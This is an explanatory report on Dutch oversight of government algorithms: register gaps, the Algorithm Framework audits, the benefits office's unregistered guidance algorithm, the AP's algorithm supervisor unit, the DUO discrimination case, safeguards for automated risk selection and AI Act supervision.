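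The auditors also found that five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, and the ADR advised the Interior Ministry to settle the matter. The sample did not include municipalities, but the same problem may well be common there because they often buy software from suppliers.

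### The Algorithm Framework

The quality of the entries matters more because the government has chosen internal control over a legal duty. That control is meant to be based on the Algorithm Framework (Algoritmekader), a guide to the legal requirements and good practice for public algorithms. It first appeared in July 2023 as an "implementation framework". Van Marum wanted to develop it into a standard that an independent IT auditor could use to test an organisation. The organisation's leaders would have to answer for the auditor's statement to elected representatives, such as a municipal council, and the results would also help regulators.

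Auditing against the framework could do more than requiring organisations to fill in a form, because an auditor can compare the paperwork with the actual system. But it depends on organisations knowing and using the framework. In its second study, the ADR tried the framework at eight central government organisations, including the tax administration, the employee insurance agency UWV and the Child Protection Board. Six had barely known about it beforehand. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complicated, and Gemeente.nu reports that the framework existed mainly "on paper".

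Only three of the eight organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, an organisation can hardly establish whether an algorithm's benefits justify its effects on people.

The ADR also found that the framework concentrates on AI and gives less attention to other algorithms, such as automated risk selection, even though the ministry had added safeguards recommended by the AP for that purpose. The auditors suggested a decision tree showing organisations which requirements apply to their type of algorithm at each stage. That might make the framework easier to use. But Van Marum assumed a working system of control when he argued for postponing a law, and a year later most of the organisations tested barely knew the guide he wanted to build it on.

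### An unregistered algorithm at the benefits office

On 5 December 2026 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the benefits office was still using an algorithm with serious flaws and had not registered it. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news agency report on the story, the office has used the algorithm, "Persoonlijk begeleiden" ("personal guidance"), since 2022. The algorithm looks for parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit because they need help reporting changes in their income or living situation on time. The office offers these parents a personal adviser.

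The algorithm is meant to help staff reach parents before a debt becomes unmanageable, which is almost the reverse of the old risk model's purpose. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the office had found the great majority of them with the algorithm.

The Court of Audit nevertheless reported major shortcomings in May 2025. Colleagues who investigate benefits abuse could read advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. The auditors feared that the office might use what parents said in confidence for supervision or fraud detection. A parent who tells an adviser that she forgot to report a pay rise might therefore be giving evidence against herself. The auditors' concern does not show that investigators used the notes this way.

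The case exposes a weakness in the government's plans for informing citizens. In his letter of November 2025, Van Marum said that when risk selection leads to a check for irregularities and then to a decision, the authority must say so in the decision, preferably with a link to information such as the register entry. He gave lower priority to informing people individually when an algorithm selects them for help, partly because authorities would also publish such algorithms in the register. He acknowledged that help and enforcement are sometimes hard to separate because the same systems serve both.

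At the benefits office the two had overlapped, and there was no entry for parents to consult. The finance ministry had planned to publish the last of the office's impactful algorithms during 2026, so the missing entry may be part of the backlog it had already admitted. Parents could have learned from an entry that the office was using software to look for them, and which data the software used. It is less certain that they would have learned about the notes, since that problem lay in who could read the advisers' files, not in how the algorithm made its selection.

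## The algorithm supervisor, 2023 to 2026

The algorithm supervisor that the coalition had promised began work in January 2023 in a new unit of the AP, the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA). Van Huffelen described its duties in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Inrichtingsnota algoritmetoezichthouder* (2022), which she sent the day after opening the Algorithm Register. The DCA would look for risks that cut across sectors, help other regulators work together, and get them to explain the rules on algorithms consistently. It received no new power to inspect, forbid or fine.

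### Tasks, money and powers

The budget for the new role was €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. In *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, the consultancy Privacy Company's advice to the Interior Ministry, Nas and Ouburg (2022) estimated that the first million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff. These staff would have to deal with at least 22 existing regulators. Nas and Ouburg warned that the first year would bring no visible improvement in supervision, because the money would go mainly into knowledge and cooperation.

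The AP also received a separate €2.61 million a year from 2023 to enforce privacy law on algorithms. In the first year that was more than two and a half times the DCA's budget. The money went to the part of the AP that could already use the GDPR to warn organisations, stop them from processing personal data, or fine them.

The DCA has a broader remit than the AP has under privacy law, but weaker powers. It looks at companies as well as public bodies, and at algorithms that use no personal data. If a city used only neighbourhood totals to decide where to send housing inspectors, privacy law would probably not apply. The DCA could warn that the system may disadvantage some groups and pass its concerns to another regulator or a ministry, but it could not make the city stop. If the city scored named residents instead, the AP could use its privacy powers.

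The Interior Ministry commissions the DCA's work and agrees its activities with the AP, while the Justice Ministry manages the money. The AP remains independent, but the arrangement is slightly awkward. The Interior Ministry also runs the register and the Algorithm Framework, and a supervisor should be free to comment on both.

### Why the government chose coordination

In 2019 the ministry had asked Hooghiemstra & Partners, the consultancy that later examined the completed IAMAs, whether regulators had enough power over government algorithms. The consultants found no legal gaps. They reasoned that an algorithm is a means by which an authority does its job, so whoever supervises the job can also supervise the algorithm. They advised against a separate supervisor for the time being, but wanted the government to review the question periodically.

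The benefits scandal partly fits this finding. The AP had the power to investigate the benefits office, so a gap in the law does not explain why more than three years passed between the first tip and its conclusions. But it is unclear whether a unit that coordinates regulators would make investigations faster.

In November 2022 the ministry held four sessions with regulators, officials, academics, campaigners and companies. Many of the experts said that no single regulator could oversee all algorithms, because the risk depends on where an organisation uses them. Judging software that helps doctors diagnose patients, for example, requires knowledge of healthcare, and the health inspectorate has more of it than a privacy regulator. The experts preferred strengthening the existing regulators.

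They also saw little use in a new complaints desk. The Netherlands already had many, and another might leave people even less sure where to go. Nas and Ouburg had pointed out that such a desk would make it easier for people to enforce their rights. Neither option would have helped much in the benefits scandal, since parents saw only that the office had cut their benefit and could hardly complain about a model they didn't know existed. In 2024 the DCA took on the more modest job of listing the existing desks and checking whether people could find them.

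### The dispute over whether it is a supervisor

Members of parliament criticised the plan within weeks, in a committee debate on 15 February 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2023). Stephan van Baarle of the opposition party DENK called the new body a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted it to walk into organisations and tell them to open their drawers and computers. Slootweg, a Christian Democrat whose party was in the coalition, thought it was perhaps closer to an expertise centre. He was glad of a first step but wanted to give the body more "teeth" later.

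Renske Leijten repeated Slootweg's phrase but was less patient than he was. She suggested that the Court of Audit might be a more logical supervisor, because it actually looks inside algorithms, and feared that placing the role at the AP would limit what parliament could do afterwards. Her motion of 28 March, *Motie van het lid Leijten* (Leijten, 2023), stated that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor but would have to work as an "expertise centre". It asked the government to organise and equip the AP to supervise how public algorithms work, what they contain and how authorities use them.

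The lower house rejected the motion on 4 April. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the vote, left-wing opposition parties supported it, as did the farmers' party BBB and the far-right FVD. All four coalition parties, including the Christian Democrats, voted against it.

Leijten's description was right about the DCA but not about the AP as a whole, which had by then fined the tax administration twice over its handling of personal data. She wanted a regulator that could both examine any government algorithm and act on what it found.

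In the February debate, Slootweg had also asked whether a supervisor can function before the law sets out what algorithms must comply with. His question applied to jobs that Van Huffelen's set-up letter listed as ones the DCA might take on later, such as checking whether authorities had carried out a human-rights assessment or filled in the register. Those jobs depended on both becoming compulsory, and neither did, so the DCA still has no such duties to enforce.

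Several members had also asked whether the AP could overrule other regulators. Van Huffelen answered in a letter of 24 May 2023 from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior that it could not. Each regulator decides how to use its own powers, and where two have authority over the same matter, they have to reach an agreement. For example, if a hospital's algorithm processes patients' data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act.

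This protects specialist regulators from a privacy authority that knows less about their field. But it also means nobody can make the final decision if they disagree, or if each expects the other to act. Van Huffelen had met seven regulators in March, who agreed that they needed to coordinate without leaving gaps. Some also complained that they already had too many consultation bodies.

### Risk reports and the student-finance case

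The DCA's most regular publication is a twice-yearly report on algorithm risks. The first, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), called for compulsory registration of public algorithms according to their risk, with a deadline for the high-risk ones. The DCA also wanted the government to identify its algorithms and their risks by mid-2024. It doubted that the AI Act would solve everything, because the producers of many high-risk systems would assess their own products and the rules would not bind anyone for years.

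The DCA gave examples from outside the benefits system. Little technical information about the police's Crime Anticipation System was public, and it had not been updated. Banks tested their money-laundering detection software for bias but did not say exactly how. The DCA admitted that it could not tell precisely how well organisations managed their algorithms, because nobody had a structured overview. This seriously hampered a body whose first task was to spot risks, and it explains why the DCA cared so much about the register.

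By the end of 2023 the DCA had surveyed other regulators about algorithm risks and advised several ministries on new rules, according to a progress letter from the Ministry of the Interior. The regulators' cooperation platform had added a forum on algorithms and AI. We can infer little from this about whether any authority changed an algorithm as a result.

The DCA faced its first real test in June 2023, when it was less than six months old. The Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants, used an algorithm to help find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Journalists reported that the checks might be discriminatory because students with a migration background were overrepresented in them. The education minister immediately stopped the use of the algorithm.

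The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded from the case that awareness of the risks was high, but that internal control in government was "not yet sufficiently robust to be relied upon". External supervision did not do much better. Journalists exposed another fraud algorithm more than two years after the benefits scandal had brought down a cabinet. The DCA had barely started, so it would be unfair to blame it for missing a system that DUO had used for years. Still, a supervisor that depends on signals from others will often learn of a problem only after someone else has found it.

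The AP relied on its older powers under the GDPR to act against DUO, and concluded in November 2024 that the checks had been discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to compensate students. The AP could establish what had gone wrong and help students obtain redress, but only after the harm was done.

Earlier that year a parliamentary inquiry into the government's fraud policy had published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It held the government, parliament and the courts responsible for the benefits scandal and warned that something similar could happen again. Better coordination between regulators can repair only a small part of a failure that involved all three branches of the state.

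### Safeguards for automated risk selection

The AP's most practical contribution is probably its October 2024 advice on automated risk selection. The state secretary for taxation had a legal problem with Article 22 of the GDPR, which forbids decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If choosing a file for a check counted as such a decision, many agencies would need a specific law for their selection software or have to switch it off.

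The AP concluded that it does not count as long as the software only determines which files staff will examine. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) lists the five conditions it attached:

- The organisation looks for discrimination beforehand and deals with it.
- It tests for discrimination periodically afterwards.
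- Any legal effects follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection has no other significant effects on the person.
- If a decision follows, the person can know that risk selection took place.

The benefits office's old model shows what these conditions would require. A staff member looked at each selected file before the office cut anyone's benefit, so the office might have argued that it met the third condition. But it is doubtful that this check was "meaningful", since staff did not know why they had received the file. The office would have failed on discrimination, and it did not tell parents about the selection. The fourth condition is less obvious but important, because waiting for a check could itself significantly affect a new applicant, even if the official later approved the claim.

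The conditions apply to AI and also to simple rules that profile people. In this respect the advice is closer to the coalition's promise than the AI Act is. But it interprets existing privacy law and creates no separate duty, so its effect depends largely on whether agencies apply it.

The cabinet responded in December 2024 that agencies already met the conditions to varying degrees but needed to improve. It promised to add the advice to the Algorithm Framework, get more selection tools into the register, and find out what agencies were doing in practice. The NPD, a network of public service agencies, commissioned a study of those practices with money from the Interior Ministry. The research firm Pro Facto carried it out in 2025 with Hooghiemstra & Partners.

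The researchers found no sign that agencies made decisions automatically based on risk selection. An employee always examined the file first, and interviewees said that agencies did not keep or share the results of the selection. Some agencies tested for discrimination, but not as a fixed part of their work. Agencies did not mention in their decisions that risk selection had played a part, although a few were working on this.

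These results rest largely on what agencies said about themselves, and the sample was not representative. Some agencies were still working out which tools they had, or whether a tool counted as risk selection. An agency that does not recognise its software as risk selection will not check it against the five conditions, so the study may well have missed the most important cases.

In their joint response, the NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026), the agencies accepted the conclusions but asked for time. They argued that public services cannot do without selection tools and would be endangered if the tools were switched off. They also asked the government not to add new rules for now. An agency that cannot check every file has to choose somehow, so their argument for selection is reasonable.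 It is a weaker reason to keep using a particular tool that nobody has tested for discrimination, because an agency could draw files at random in the meantime.

One obstacle is that an agency needs data on ethnic origin to find out whether a model selects people of a certain origin more often, but privacy law protects such data especially strictly. The agencies did not know whether the GDPR allowed them to use it for this purpose. In September 2026 the AP gave the tax administration a partial answer, allowing it to use such special personal data to check for discrimination in exceptional cases, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026).

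The Interior Ministry is helping to develop testing methods, including a technical standard for profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. In his June 2026 letter, state secretary Eric van der Burg promised research into whether a specific law on risk selection would protect citizens better. The AP had not thought such a law necessary if agencies met its five conditions, but many agencies do not yet meet all of them.

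### The tax administration in 2026

The AP has kept the tax administration under special supervision since 2024. The government sent parliament the results for the period up to mid-2026 with a letter of 11 November, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). The AP checked twelve aspects of privacy protection, and the tax administration failed on ten, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026).

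Two of the failures concern the conditions for risk selection. The tax administration could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention where it used algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination by automated selection criteria. Five months earlier, Van der Burg had written that the agencies studied always had meaningful human intervention between a selection and a decision. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because an employee may examine a file properly without leaving proof. But they show that a regulator can learn much more by asking for evidence than researchers can from interviews.

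The other, more ordinary failures were that the tax administration did not adequately record who looked at which data and that too many employees had access to some systems, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Without such records, it is difficult to find out whether staff have used an algorithm's risk score for another purpose. The AP saw improvements but found them slow. A spokesperson for the tax administration said it would take several more years to get data protection in order everywhere.

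This is the same organisation whose conduct led to the promise of an algorithm supervisor. Almost six years after the cabinet fell, the AP was monitoring the organisation closely and telling the public what was wrong, a change from its slow investigation of the benefits office. But the AP was acting as a privacy regulator, using powers it had before the DCA existed.

### The AI Act and a smaller budget

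The AI Act gives the AP further work. In November 2023 the AP and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) jointly advised the government on supervision under the act. Their *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023) proposed that existing market regulators supervise AI in products they already oversee, such as machines, with the RDI as coordinator. The AP would coordinate supervision of high-risk uses that mainly affect fundamental rights, in fields such as education, policing and public services, but the regulator responsible for each field would keep the final say. Some of these fields, including parts of public services, had no obvious regulator, and the two bodies saw a need for one with a broad remit to cover them.

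The government has since designated the AP, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and several other bodies as authorities for protecting fundamental rights under the act. The AP is also to help prevent the AI practices that the act prohibits, and it will receive the results of FRIAs. Much of this work concerns binding rules, unlike the DCA's original tasks. The AP will still have to rely on privacy law for selection software outside the act.

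The AP's total budget for 2027 is €56.8 million, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). Under current plans it will fall to €49.4 million by 2030, while the AP says it needs €100 million. The AP already struggles to handle privacy complaints on time. The algorithm supervisor's €3.6 million a year is about 6% of the AP's 2026 budget. Even if the government spares that money, cuts elsewhere in the AP could leave fewer people to investigate the risks that the DCA identifies.
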